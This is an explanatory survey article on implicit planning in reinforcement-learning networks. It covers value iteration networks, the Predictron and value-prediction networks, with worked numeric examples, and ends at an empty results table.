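# Implicit planning in model-free networks and the value-equivalence principle

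## Values, models and what counts as planning

Implicit planning is planning-like computation that a neural network learns in training, without a programmer writing a search procedure into it or giving it an accurate model of its surroundings. It is studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour through rewards. Most of the work dates from 2016 onwards. Earlier researchers built networks whose layers mirrored a known planning algorithm, while later ones trained general-purpose networks and then looked inside them for plans. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) proposed a related idea, that a model used for planning need not reproduce the world so long as it leads to the same estimates of value as an accurate model would where the agent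 will use it.

### State values and action values

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward and moves to a next state $s'$, perhaps with some randomness. In a box-pushing puzzle, the state is the layout of the board, the actions are moves in four directions, and the agent receives a reward when a box reaches its target. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.97$, a reward of 10 that arrives after 30 steps adds about 4 to the discounted total.

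The state value $v_\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward for the first move out of $s$, $R_2$ is the reward for the second, and so on. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the policy's choices and the randomness of the world.

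The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$, regardless of what the policy would have chosen, and then follows $\pi$. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, $q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v_\pi(S')]$.

Nobody can add up an endless series of rewards term by term, but the recursive form of that last equation offers a way round. The Bellman operator takes any guess $v$ at the state values and returns a new guess:

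$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Here $A$ is an action drawn from the policy and $S'$ is the next state, drawn from the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$. For example, if a state pays a reward of 1 and always leads back to itself, with $\gamma = 0.9$, then starting from a guess of 0, the first application gives 1, the second gives $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$, and the third gives 2.71. The sequence approaches the true value, 10, because each application removes a tenth of the remaining error. In general, repeated application converges to $v_\pi$ from any starting guess. If the update uses the best action instead of averaging over the policy's actions, it converges to the values of the best possible policy.

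An agent that has to act cannot substitute state values for action values, even though the two look almost interchangeable on paper. Suppose the agent is in state A and can go left to state X, which has value 2, or right to state Y, which has value 5. Neither move gives an immediate reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $q(\text{A, left}) = 1.8$ and $q(\text{A, right}) = 4.5$. An agent that has stored these two numbers compares them and goes right, without needing any information about what lies there.

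If the agent has only the state values $v(\text{X}) = 2$, $v(\text{Y}) = 5$ and, for a policy that heads for Y, $v(\text{A}) = 4.5$, it cannot tell from them which action is best, because they don't show which state each action leads to. If the two exits were swapped, so that left led to Y and right to X, a policy that still headed for Y would have the same three state values, but the correct action would be reversed.

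The agent lacks a model, meaning anything that gives the reward and the next state for a state and an action. With a model, it can compute $r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')$ for each action and choose the action with the larger result, which is one-step lookahead. The model has to include rewards as well as next states. If going left gave an immediate reward of 3, $q(\text{A, left})$ would be 4.8, and the agent should go left even though the next state has a lower value. Otherwise, the model can be very simple. For this choice, it only needs to map left to something with value 2 and right to something with value 5, and it can leave out everything else about X and Y. Value equivalence builds on that observation.

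An agent can act on $q$ by comparing numbers, but to act on $v$ it also needs a model. So finding state values inside a network does not yet explain how the network chooses actions. Finding action values would explain more, but they are not a plan either. The value of 4.5 for going right is a total that does not show which later moves contribute to it.

### Training without a model, and planning with one

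In reinforcement learning, the agent usually does not know $p$ and $r$, so it cannot apply the Bellman operator directly. Grimm and colleagues describe two standard remedies. In model-free learning, the agent works with action values and estimates the expectation from samples. For example, if it goes right from A, receives no reward and lands in Y, it moves its stored $q(\text{A, right})$ slightly towards $0 + 0.9 \times 5$. It does not record that going right led to Y. In model-based learning, the agent uses the same experience to fit approximations $\tilde{r}$ and $\tilde{p}$, then computes the Bellman update with these in place of the true reward and transition functions.

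The two agents respond differently when the world changes. If the value of Y falls from 5 to 1, the model-based agent recomputes as soon as it has the new figure, gets 0.9 for going right and 1.8 for going left, and turns left. The model-free agent keeps its stored value of 4.5 until it has gone right again, probably several times. McGill University's *Model-Based RL* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives a similar reason for going beyond model-free methods: when some parts of a problem change, others stay the same.

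Many model-free agents also do without action values. In actor-critic training, one output of the network (the actor) gives the policy directly and another (the critic) estimates the state value. The critic's estimate serves as a baseline, and training makes an action more likely when it leads to a return above that estimate. Such an agent can have a good estimate of $v$ but no explicit model, and it doesn't need a model to choose actions because the actor chooses them.

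"Model-free" therefore describes how the network was trained and doesn't specify what it ends up computing. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, are careful to write that model-free agents lack an *explicit* world model. Training might still have produced an implicit one.

The McGill University slides use "planning" for any improvement of a policy or value function using a model. In background planning, an agent can run imagined moves through its model and correct its stored values long before it has to act, so that it only has to look up the answer when it chooses. Decision-time planning starts from the agent's current state and picks the next action. The dispute over model-free networks concerns decision-time planning, and Bush and colleagues exclude background planning from their definition.

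Bush and colleagues also sort decision-time planners by how much of the planning process the designers supplied. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, runs a handwritten search over the known rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, keeps the handwritten search but learns the model. Thinker learns both its model and how to search. They list the deep repeated ConvLSTM agent (DRC), a general-purpose recurrent network, as the only agent with neither an explicit model nor an explicit search, and only as a potential example. Three groups of researchers also developed their tests of planning for the DRC.

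### Three tests of planning

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They named behavioural properties that a planning agent should show, rather than defining planning by its mechanism. They left open whether a definition should exclude a deep network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly but does no explicit lookahead.

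Guez and colleagues tested for three behaviours expected of an agent that plans. The first is generalisation, because a planner can work out the value of the chess position in front of it, whereas no simple function can hold an accurate value for every position. They tested this on randomly generated puzzles, many of them in Sokoban, a game in which the agent pushes boxes on to targets and can never pull them back. The second is data efficiency, because the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of each position. To test this, they cut the number of training puzzles from 900,000 to 10,000 and then to 1,000. The third is a gain from extra thinking time, which should matter most where a wrong move cannot be undone. They forced the trained agent to begin a puzzle with up to ten steps in which its actions had no effect, and counted how many more puzzles it solved.

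Researchers can apply this test without examining a network's internals, and it applies equally to all architectures. However, it sets no threshold for what counts as planning. Guez and colleagues compare networks with one another, so their conclusion is a matter of degree. A more serious problem is that something other than planning might produce the same behaviour. For example, extra time could help a recurrent network because information about a distant wall needs several passes to cross the board, even if the network computes nothing about future actions. Bush and colleagues raise the general concern that learned heuristics might only look like planning, which is why they examine the network's internals.

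Their own definition treats plans as sequences of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. This stays close to older definitions in classical AI and neuroscience, but drops the requirement, common in reinforcement learning, that the predictions come from an explicit model.

Two of the conditions are easy to test experimentally. To find a plan, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads future moves from the network's activations. To show influence, they edit the activations to encode a different plan and check whether the agent follows it. Evaluation is harder to test. Bush and colleagues accept evidence such as the agent avoiding or improving a bad plan. A sceptic could object that the network may have learned a rule that erases any path touching a wall, without estimating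 how well the path would turn out. Whether such a rule counts as evaluation depends partly on what "evaluation" means.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, complain that the original claim about the DRC never made precise what planning meant. Their remedy is to separate having a plan from searching for one. A plan is again a sequence of future actions. Write $z_t$ for the network's activations now, $s_k$ for the state of the environment at some later time $k$, and $a_k$ for the action that the agent takes then. The network causally represents a plan if some simple model $m$, such as a logistic regression, satisfies

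$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$$

on average over later times, and if edits to $z_t$ change the agent's later actions in the way that $m$ predicts. A good deal hangs on the word "simple". The model $m$ receives the future state as an input, so a powerful $m$ could work out a sensible move from $s_k$ alone and would discover a "plan" in any competent agent.

Search requires more than having a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define a search algorithm as one that generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The plans may be partial and the evaluation may rely on rough heuristics, but the algorithm must choose among competing plans. An agent that builds one plan and revises it as it goes would have a plan without search. Taufeeque and colleagues, with low confidence, place the DRC roughly in this category after failing to find values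 attached to competing plans.

An imagined agent that walks through mazes shows how widely the verdicts can differ. For each move, its network draws a route on a grid-shaped memory, square by square from the agent's position. When the route hits a dead end, the network erases it back to the last fork and tries the other branch. The drawing stops when the route reaches the exit or after forty passes. The agent then takes one step along the route, the memory resets, and the network starts drawing again.

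This agent gets a mixed result on the behavioural test. Its drawing rule is the same on every square, so it should cope with new mazes and not need many to learn from. But extra time does not help it. After a step with no effect, it faces the same maze with an empty memory, runs the same forty passes and arrives at the same route. By Bush and colleagues' conditions the agent does plan, because the route exists before the agent walks it, the prospect of a dead end changes the route, and the agent follows it.

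The agent has a causally represented plan by the definitions of Taufeeque and colleagues, since a simple probe could read the route and editing the memory would redirect the agent. On a strict reading it does not search, because its memory never holds two complete routes to compare and it accepts the first route that reaches the exit, even if a shorter one exists. This reading is debatable, since classical AI counts this kind of backtracking as depth-first search. The network did generate and reject a partial plan when it abandoned a branch, but it did not select between plans by value.

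Small design changes alter these results. If the memory persists from one step to the next, the network can use extra time to extend a half-finished route. The agent then shows all of the behavioural properties, although it evaluates routes the same way as before. Alternatively, the network could store the value of standing on each square instead of a direction, with values spreading outwards from the exit by one square per pass. The agent moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value. It still generalises and benefits from extra time, but the network stores no sequence of actions.

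A probe that sees a square and its neighbours could still work out a direction by picking the neighbour with the largest number. But the probe would then be supplying the fact that "up" leads to the square above. That fact is a small model, like the one the agent in state A needed before it could use the values of X and Y. The maze-walker must have it somewhere too, whether its designers built it in or it learned it in training. Value iteration networks, from 2016, build the spreading of values into their layers.

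## Value iteration networks, 2016

Value iteration is the classical algorithm for spreading values outwards from a goal. It starts from any guess at the state values, usually zero everywhere, and repeats two operations on all states at once:

$$q_n(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v_n(S')\right], \qquad v_{n+1}(s) = \max_a q_n(s,a)$$

The first operation is one-step lookahead, and the second sets each state's new value to the value of its best action. Together they form the Bellman optimality operator, so after enough repetitions an agent that picks the action with the largest $q$ acts optimally. But the algorithm needs the true $r$ and $p$, and a set of states small enough to sweep through many times.

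In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) observed that image-recognition networks already perform both operations on a grid. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a kernel, over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. If the states are squares on a map and each move leads to a neighbouring square, the expectation over next states is also a weighted sum over a small patch. A separate kernel for each action therefore produces a map of that action's values, and taking the maximum across these maps at each square gives the map of state values. Gradients can flow through all of these steps, so errors in the agent's final choice of action can train the rewards and transitions inside the planner.

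### From the algorithm to the layers

A value iteration network (VIN) first passes an image of the map, with obstacles in one channel and the goal in another, through a small convolutional network that outputs a reward map $\bar r$, with one number per square. The planning module then repeats the following update $K$ times, starting from $\bar v_0 = 0$:

$$\bar q_k(x,a) = \sum_{d}\left(w^r_{a,d}\,\bar r(x+d) + w^v_{a,d}\,\bar v_{k-1}(x+d)\right), \qquad \bar v_k(x) = \max_a \bar q_k(x,a)$$

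Here $x$ is a square and $d$ runs over the nine positions of a $3 \times 3$ patch centred on it. The weights $w^v$ stand in for the transition probabilities multiplied by the discount factor. The bars mark quantities in the network's internal problem, which may differ from the real one.

After the last iteration, the network reads the action values at the square $x_0$ where the agent stands and ignores the rest of the map. Tamar and colleagues call this step attention. A final layer with weights $W$ turns the values into action probabilities:

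$$\pi(\cdot|s) \propto \exp\left(W^\top \bar q_K(x_0,\cdot)\right)$$

A grid of six squares is enough to follow the arithmetic. The top row holds square A, a wall and the goal, and the bottom row holds B, C and D. The only open route from A to the goal runs down to B, right through C to D, and up. Suppose the reward map gives 10 to the goal, −10 to the wall and 0 to everything else. There are four actions, and the kernel for each puts a weight of 1 on the reward and 0.9 on the value of the square in that direction. Squares beyond the edge count as 0. The state values then develop as follows:

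| Iteration | A | Wall | Goal | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 18.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 18.1 | 16.29 | 8.1 | 16.29 | 18.1 |

In the first iteration, only the two squares next to the goal gain value. In the second, C gets $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for moving to D, and in the third, B gets $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ for moving to C. The fourth iteration reaches A, where going down is worth $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$ and going right, into the wall, is worth $-10 + 0.9 \times 18.1 = 6.29$, so the agent correctly goes down. Reaching a square four moves from the goal takes at least four iterations because information travels one square per iteration.

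Some of these values are wrong for the maze. The wall has a high value although nobody can stand on it. D reaches 18.1 instead of its true value of 10 because the update lets an imaginary agent step off the goal and back on to collect the reward twice. Even so, after four iterations the action with the highest value on each open square follows the correct route. This depends on the size of the wall penalty. With a penalty of 1 instead of 10, going right from A would be worth 15.29 at the fourth iteration, and the agent would walk into the wall.

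### What training can and cannot change

The designers fix the form of the update, which computes separate action-value maps and then takes their maximum to get a state-value map. They also fix the grid, the patch size, the number of iterations and the use of the same kernels across all squares and iterations. Training sets the reward network, the kernels and the final layer.

Training does not push the learned rewards and kernels towards the real ones. It compares the network's action with an expert's, or reinforces actions that led to high reward, but it never compares $\bar r$ with a reward the agent received or a kernel with a move it made. The kernel weights do not have to be positive or add up to one, and Tamar and colleagues gave the network ten internal actions when the agent had eight moves. Many different internal problems lead to the same behaviour. For example, tripling every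 reward triples every action value and leaves their order unchanged. Grimm and colleagues later included VINs among methods for finding value-equivalent models.

The learned model penalizes walls, whereas walls in a real maze only block movement. Tamar and colleagues plotted a learned reward map that was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. In *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018), Lee, Parisotto and colleagues explain the penalty as a workaround, since a kernel shared by all squares cannot represent a move that works in one place and fails in another. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) attributes the same limit to the convolution, which makes the transition probabilities identical at every position. The general design in the 2016 paper allows transitions that depend on the map, but the grid experiments did not use them.

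Whether a VIN holds a plan depends on which part of Taufeeque and colleagues' definition one applies. Its activations contain action values for every square, so a very simple model can predict a later move by looking up the largest value at the square where the agent will then be. But the network has no memory and recomputes these values at every step, so editing them once would change only one action. To change the rest of the route, a researcher would have to repeat the edit at each step.

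### The original experiments

Tamar and colleagues trained their networks on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths each. They trained each network to copy the optimal move, one of eight directions, at each step. They set $K$ to 10, 20 and 36 for the three grid sizes, so that information from the goal could reach every square. One comparison network was an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) with five layers. The other, a fully convolutional network (FCN), had first-layer filters that spanned the whole image, so it could relate distant squares immediately. The table gives the share of unseen maps on which each network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

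| Grid | VIN | CNN | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grid, the FCN predicted single moves slightly better than the VIN, with an error of 0.09 against 0.11, but completed far fewer routes. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route. Some of these errors may not be real mistakes, since a move along an equally short path counts as an error if the expert took a different one.

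The VIN was also much deeper than its rivals, so depth rather than planning could explain its lead. To check this, Tamar and colleagues trained a version with separate weights for each iteration. On 16 × 16 grids, it succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the standard VIN. With a fifth of the training data, the rates were 91.9% and 98.2%. Repeating the same update therefore helps, especially when data are scarce. But the version with separate weights still beat the ordinary CNN by eight points, so much of the advantage probably comes from depth and the local spreading of information, and doesn't depend on copying value iteration faithfully.

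These networks learned by imitating an optimal planner. A smaller experiment used reinforcement learning instead, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for every other step. The maps became harder during training. The VIN solved 90.9% of new 8 × 8 maps and the CNN solved 86.9%. On 16 × 16 maps, the VIN solved 82.5% and the CNN 33.1%, although the CNN had twice as many training iterations. These results are the most relevant to model-free planning, because no expert supplied the correct moves.

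Three further tasks took the VIN away from clean grids:

- **Mars terrain.** The network had to avoid slopes of 10 degrees or more using only overhead photographs, and it succeeded on 84.8% of maps. An exact planner working from the output of a separate obstacle classifier, which had trained on true elevation labels, managed 90.3%.
- **Continuous control.** The agent pushed a particle with mass and inertia around obstacles, while the VIN planned on a coarse 16 × 16 grid. On new layouts the particle ended at an average distance of 0.35 from the target, against 0.59 for a CNN. Here Tamar and colleagues started the kernels off with the correct grid moves, so the network did not have to discover them.
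- **Web navigation.** The agent followed links through a children's version of Wikipedia to find a page that matched a query. Starting from the root page, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and a network without planning on 1,025. From random pages the counts were 346 and 304 of 4,000.

The web result only weakly supports the method, because the VIN planned on less than 3% of the site's pages and took its transitions directly from the known links between them. The large gains are all in navigation, where the designers could lay out the internal states as a map of the real ones. Guez and colleagues later tested a VIN alongside the DRC on puzzles that fit this layout less well.

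### Is the planning structure worth keeping?

Lee and colleagues pointed out that a VIN is an unusual recurrent network, whose memory holds one number per square and whose activation function is a maximum over channels. Earlier research had found that recurrent networks without gates are hard to train, and VINs had the same problem. Their accuracy fluctuated during training, varied with the random seed and sometimes collapsed when the kernels were large.

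The replacement, the gated path planning network (GPPN), keeps the convolutions and the repetition but swaps the maximum for a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, which uses learned gates to control what each square's memory keeps. Lee and colleagues measured how often the predicted path was as short as possible. On 15 × 15 mazes with moves in four directions, the GPPN scored 99.2% and the VIN 93.9%. With 10,000 training mazes instead of 25,000, the gap grew, to 97.8% against 90.3%, although Lee and colleagues had expected the VIN's built-in structure to help most with little data. They concluded that a good path planner does not need the VIN's structure, but acknowledged that the VIN's training difficulties could be hiding a benefit of that structure.

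Lee and colleagues also compared a trained VIN with exact value iteration on mazes where the agent can only move forward or turn by 90 degrees. With 20 iterations each, exact value iteration found optimal paths from 85.1% of positions and the VIN from 97.8%, so the VIN cannot simply have been running value iteration on the true model. Lee and colleagues found no clear reason for the VIN's strong performance, though a plausible explanation is that exact value iteration uses an iteration on every turn, whereas the VIN can learn to spread values across squares and leave the turns to its final layer.

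Tests on longer paths strengthened the case for the planning structure. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used winding 25 × 25 mazes and grouped the results by the length of the shortest path. On paths of 60 to 130 steps, a plain 30-layer VIN succeeded 49% of the time and the best GPPN 29%. On paths of 130 to 230 steps, the GPPN succeeded less than 3% of the time at every depth tested. Averages over all starting positions had obscured these low success rates because most paths in such mazes are short. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks with less planning structure tend to learn patterns that suit short paths.

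Adding layers to a plain VIN does not enable it to plan long paths. At 150 layers, its success rate fell to 0.2% even on the shortest paths. One cause is that the maximum passes the training signal only through the highest-valued action, so the same few connections keep receiving it. The highway VIN adds shortcuts that carry values past several layers at once, and exploratory layers that follow randomly chosen actions during training. It uses another maximum to discard any value from the exploratory layers that is lower than the ordinary update's. With 300 layers, this network solved 90% of the longest group of paths, while a version with only the shortcuts solved at most 17%.

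Several of the same researchers then changed the internal model in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Their dynamic transition VIN (DT-VIN) computes a separate transition kernel for each square from the patch of maze around it, so it can represent a wall as a blocked move. It needs only 324 weights to produce these kernels, compared with 36 in the shared kernels of a VIN with the same four actions. The training objective also scores the action choices of intermediate layers, but only those deep enough for information from the goal to have reached the start.

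On 100 × 100 mazes with shortest paths of 1,200 to 1,800 steps, the 5,000-layer DT-VIN succeeded 88.7% of the time, while the VIN, the GPPN and the highway VIN scored zero. In 2018, Lee and colleagues had tried kernels that depend on the maze, but their version did worse than an ordinary VIN and its results varied widely between runs. DT-VIN differs by forcing the weights of each kernel to be positive and sum to one, like probabilities. Without that constraint, training failed on every task.

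DT-VIN shows that a network with the structure of value iteration can plan over very long distances once it trains properly. Whether a gated network could do the same remains open, because memory limits kept the GPPN to 600 layers on the largest mazes. DT-VIN's training objective also uses the true length of the shortest path, which an agent learning from rewards would have to estimate. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (Zhao, Xu and Wong, 2022) addresses the computational demands of depth in another way. Once value iteration has converged, another update leaves the values unchanged, and the method uses this condition to compute gradients without going back through each iteration. The backward pass then takes the same amount of computation however far ahead the network plans.

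### One number per state

A VIN compresses everything it carries forward about a square into one value. Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, argue that this kind of compression creates an "algorithmic bottleneck". Value iteration guarantees a good policy only if its inputs are correct, and a network that has seen little data will predict some rewards badly. The later steps then have no other information to correct those predictions. Deac and colleagues aim this criticism mainly at ATreeC, a network that expands a small tree of imagined states and predicts a reward and a value for each. They make a more basic objection to VINs, that the designer must know in advance which states are neighbours.

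Their alternative, XLVIN, represents each state by a vector. A learned transition model predicts the vectors of neighbouring states, and a graph neural network combines them by passing messages along the links between states. Deac and colleagues first trained the graph network to imitate value iteration on random artificial problems, then froze it and discarded the parts that convert between vectors and single numbers. After training on only ten recorded attempts at balancing a pole on a cart, XLVIN scored 199, compared with 117 for ATreeC and 105 for a model-free agent without a planner.

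The score does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because XLVIN also had a component already trained to do value iteration. In a more direct test, Deac and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of exact value iteration and to XLVIN's vectors, and the policy from exact value iteration deteriorated faster. But noise of the same size is not equally harmful in both cases, since a vector can store information redundantly. The argument is plausible and the experiments support it, but they do not show how much of XLVIN's advantage comes from the wider representation.

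Linear probes trained to read the true optimal state values from XLVIN's vectors in 8 × 8 mazes recovered them almost perfectly after the graph network had run. Before it had run, the probes already explained about 85% of the variation in those values. Most of the value information was therefore present before the planning steps, so finding it in a network's activations would not show that planning had produced it.

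### Value iteration networks in 2025 and 2026

The method remains in use for navigation. In the 2025 conference version of the DT-VIN paper, Wang et al. added tests on continuous control and on route-finding for a lunar rover. Progress has been slower where the map is not fully visible. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) noted that researchers had evaluated VINs only where the whole map was known, and coupled one to a network that builds a map from what a robot sees. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) found that a VIN often got stuck at a false peak in its value map and stopped moving. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) still describes such networks as mostly limited to settings with little or no uncertainty. The paper's planning module puts extra weight on locating the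 agent before pursuing the reward.

Other recent work also applies a shared layer repeatedly but keeps less of the VIN's structure. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) describes a network that plans this way over a graph of states. The network passes vectors between states, as XLVIN does, and a bias term ties the flow of information to the transitions the agent has observed. *Looped Actor* (2026), which classes VINs as an early approach that embeds an algorithm in the network, goes further by repeating a general-purpose block without prescribing any planning algorithm. The number of repetitions varies with the state, whereas a VIN runs the same $K$ iterations regardless of the distance to the goal.

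## The Predictron and tree-shaped networks, 2016 to 2018

*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) removed the value iteration network's need for a map laid out in advance. Its network computes a single latent state from an image, then repeatedly predicts the next one. These states need not resemble real ones, and an internal step need not last as long as a real one, so one step might carry the agent to the end of a corridor. The only requirement is that the rewards and values along the imagined sequence add up to the right total.

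### Rolling a latent state forward

An encoder turns the input into a latent state $z^0$. A core network, usually with the same weights at each step, then takes $z^k$ and outputs the next latent state $z^{k+1}$, a reward $r^{k+1}$, a discount $\gamma^{k+1}$ and a mixing weight $\lambda^k$. Superscripts count internal steps. A small separate network estimates $v^k$, the value of everything that comes after $z^k$. The discount is a prediction between 0 and 1 instead of a constant, so the network can end an imagined sequence by predicting a discount of 0.

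Stopping after $k$ steps gives the $k$-step return, which adds up the discounted rewards so far and fills in the rest with the value estimate:

$$g^k = r^1 + \gamma^1\left(r^2 + \gamma^2\left(\dots + \gamma^{k-1}\left(r^k + \gamma^k v^k\right)\dots\right)\right)$$

With no steps, $g^0 = v^0$, which is what an ordinary model-free value network would output. The Predictron computes the returns for all depths up to a maximum $K$ and mixes them:

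$$g^\lambda = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w^k g^k, \qquad w^k = \begin{cases}(1-\lambda^k)\,\lambda^0\lambda^1\cdots\lambda^{k-1} & k < K\\ \lambda^0\lambda^1\cdots\lambda^{K-1} & k = K\end{cases}$$

Each $\lambda^k$ acts as a gate. When it is 0, the network ignores all steps deeper than $k$. When it is 1, the network gives no weight to the return at step $k$ and relies on the deeper steps. The following table shows an example with three steps.

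| Step $k$ | Reward $r^k$ | Discount $\gamma^k$ | Value $v^k$ | Gate $\lambda^k$ | Return $g^k$ | Weight $w^k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.75 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.5 | 7.48 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 9.1 | 0.3 |

The two-step return is $1 + 0.9 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 8) = 7.48$. The third step brings a reward of 10 and ends the sequence, so the three-step return is $1 + 0.9 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 10) = 9.1$. The weighted mixture is 6.87.

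Suppose the real return is 9.1. Training then moves all four returns towards 9.1 and separately adjusts the gates to bring the mixture closer, here by putting more weight on the third step. The errors flow back through the values, discounts, rewards and latent states, but training never compares an internal reward with a real one.

The consistency update doesn't use the real return. It holds the mixture fixed and moves each $g^k$ towards it, so it can use inputs with no recorded outcome. In the example, it would raise 4 and 5.5 towards 6.87 and lower 7.48 and 9.1, even though 9.1 was correct. Making the estimates agree can therefore spread an error as well as remove one, so the method also needs real outcomes. Silver and colleagues alternated the two kinds of update on random mazes. For the same number of labelled mazes, adding one consistency update per labelled update reduced the prediction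 error, and adding nine reduced it further.

*Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to agents that choose actions. An update that adjusted both sides of the Bellman equation did badly, probably because a network can satisfy the equation by predicting zero for every reward and value. A version that held the target fixed, as the Predictron does, learned faster than the baseline agent in all but one of six environments (Sokoban and five Atari games).

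### Mazes and pool

Silver and colleagues first tested whether the Predictron could trace a path. They generated 13 × 13 mazes with walls on about 15% of the squares and moved an agent through each for 60 steps. The agent followed a fixed rule that depended only on the four adjoining squares. Given the maze and the starting position, the network had to predict which squares the agent would visit. They trained it on the finished set of squares, without the agent's individual moves.

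The predictions were almost perfect on the training mazes. Silver and colleagues plotted what each internal step contributed in six examples, and the path grew outwards from the starting square, often by several moves per step. An easy path was complete after two steps. They concluded that sequential plans had emerged spontaneously. However, the network's design may partly explain why the path grew outwards. Each internal step applies three convolutions with 3 × 3 windows, so information about the path can spread at most three squares per step through the latent state.

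The Predictron and ordinary deep networks were compared on two harder tasks. In 20 × 20 mazes, each network had to predict which of the 20 squares on the diagonal had an open route to the bottom-right corner. In simulated pool, each network received five frames of a table with four balls and predicted 14 kinds of event for each ball, such as a collision or falling into a particular pocket. Each event was predicted with five discount factors, making 280 values in total.

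The comparison networks had up to 52 layers, with or without shared weights and with or without shortcuts between layers. The Predictron had a lower error than the corresponding network in every case and at all four depths tested. A Predictron with 1.28 million parameters also beat a conventional network with 4.85 million, so its advantage was not due to size. When Silver and colleagues varied the parts of the design, the internal rewards and discounts made the greatest difference, and the gates helped too, especially in pool. A separate gate for each prediction worked better than a single shared one, so it helped to let different questions use different depths.

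They also used the predictions to choose shots. For each arrangement of balls, they considered 128 angles and two speeds for the white ball, used the network to estimate how likely each of the 256 shots was to pocket a coloured ball, and played the one with the highest estimate in the simulator. Over 50 attempts, this method pocketed 27 balls, compared with 10 for an equally deep convolutional network.

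A program outside the network, written by the researchers, chose among shots by presenting them to the network one at a time and picking the one with the highest score. The Predictron has no input for an action. Its core maps each latent state to one successor, so every input leads to one imagined future. The values it predicts describe whatever process generated the training data, which was a fixed policy in the first maze task and only the physics of the table in pool. In their theory of value equivalence, Grimm and colleagues therefore treat this setting as one with a single policy to match.

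The Predictron therefore simulates futures and encodes state values without searching, since it never compares courses of action. A researcher who examined its activations without knowing the design would find a value estimate at every internal step and a total that changed from step to step, and could easily mistake this for an agent considering its options. The maze result is closer to planning because the network predicts the effects of a series of moves, but the fixed rule has already determined every move.

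### Adding actions

*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions as inputs to the imagined steps. The network (VPN) takes a latent state $z$ and an action $a$ and predicts the reward, the discount and the next latent state $z'$. The action can be an option, a course of action that lasts several time steps, such as walking to the next junction. The network predicts the discount because a longer option delays later rewards more.

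With actions in the model, the agent can compare futures. Planning to depth $d$ gives each action the value

$$q^d(z,a) = r + \gamma\, v^d(z'), \qquad v^d(z) = \begin{cases} v(z) & d = 1\\ \frac{1}{d}\,v(z) + \frac{d-1}{d}\max_{a} q^{d-1}(z,a) & d > 1\end{cases}$$

At depth 1 this is one-step lookahead. At greater depths, the network averages its direct estimate of an imagined state's value with the result of looking further ahead. To limit computation, Oh and colleagues expanded only the four most promising actions at each of the first three levels and the best one after that.

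They trained the network on sequences of actions the agent had taken, comparing the predicted rewards, discounts and values with what followed. Each internal step therefore corresponds to a real one, unlike in the Predictron. But the network isn't trained to predict the next image, so $z'$ only has to support the right predictions of reward and value.

The main test was a maze game in which the agent has 20 time steps to collect as many of eight goals as it can. Each goal adds 2 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.2. In the random version, goals sometimes move and options sometimes repeat. One comparison was a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard model-free network that outputs action values directly. Another was an observation prediction network (OPN), which plans in the same way but predicts the next image and then estimates its value. The numbers in brackets give the planning depth,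 and the greedy rule always heads for the nearest goal.

| Average reward | Fixed, familiar mazes | Fixed, more walls | Random, familiar mazes | Random, more walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
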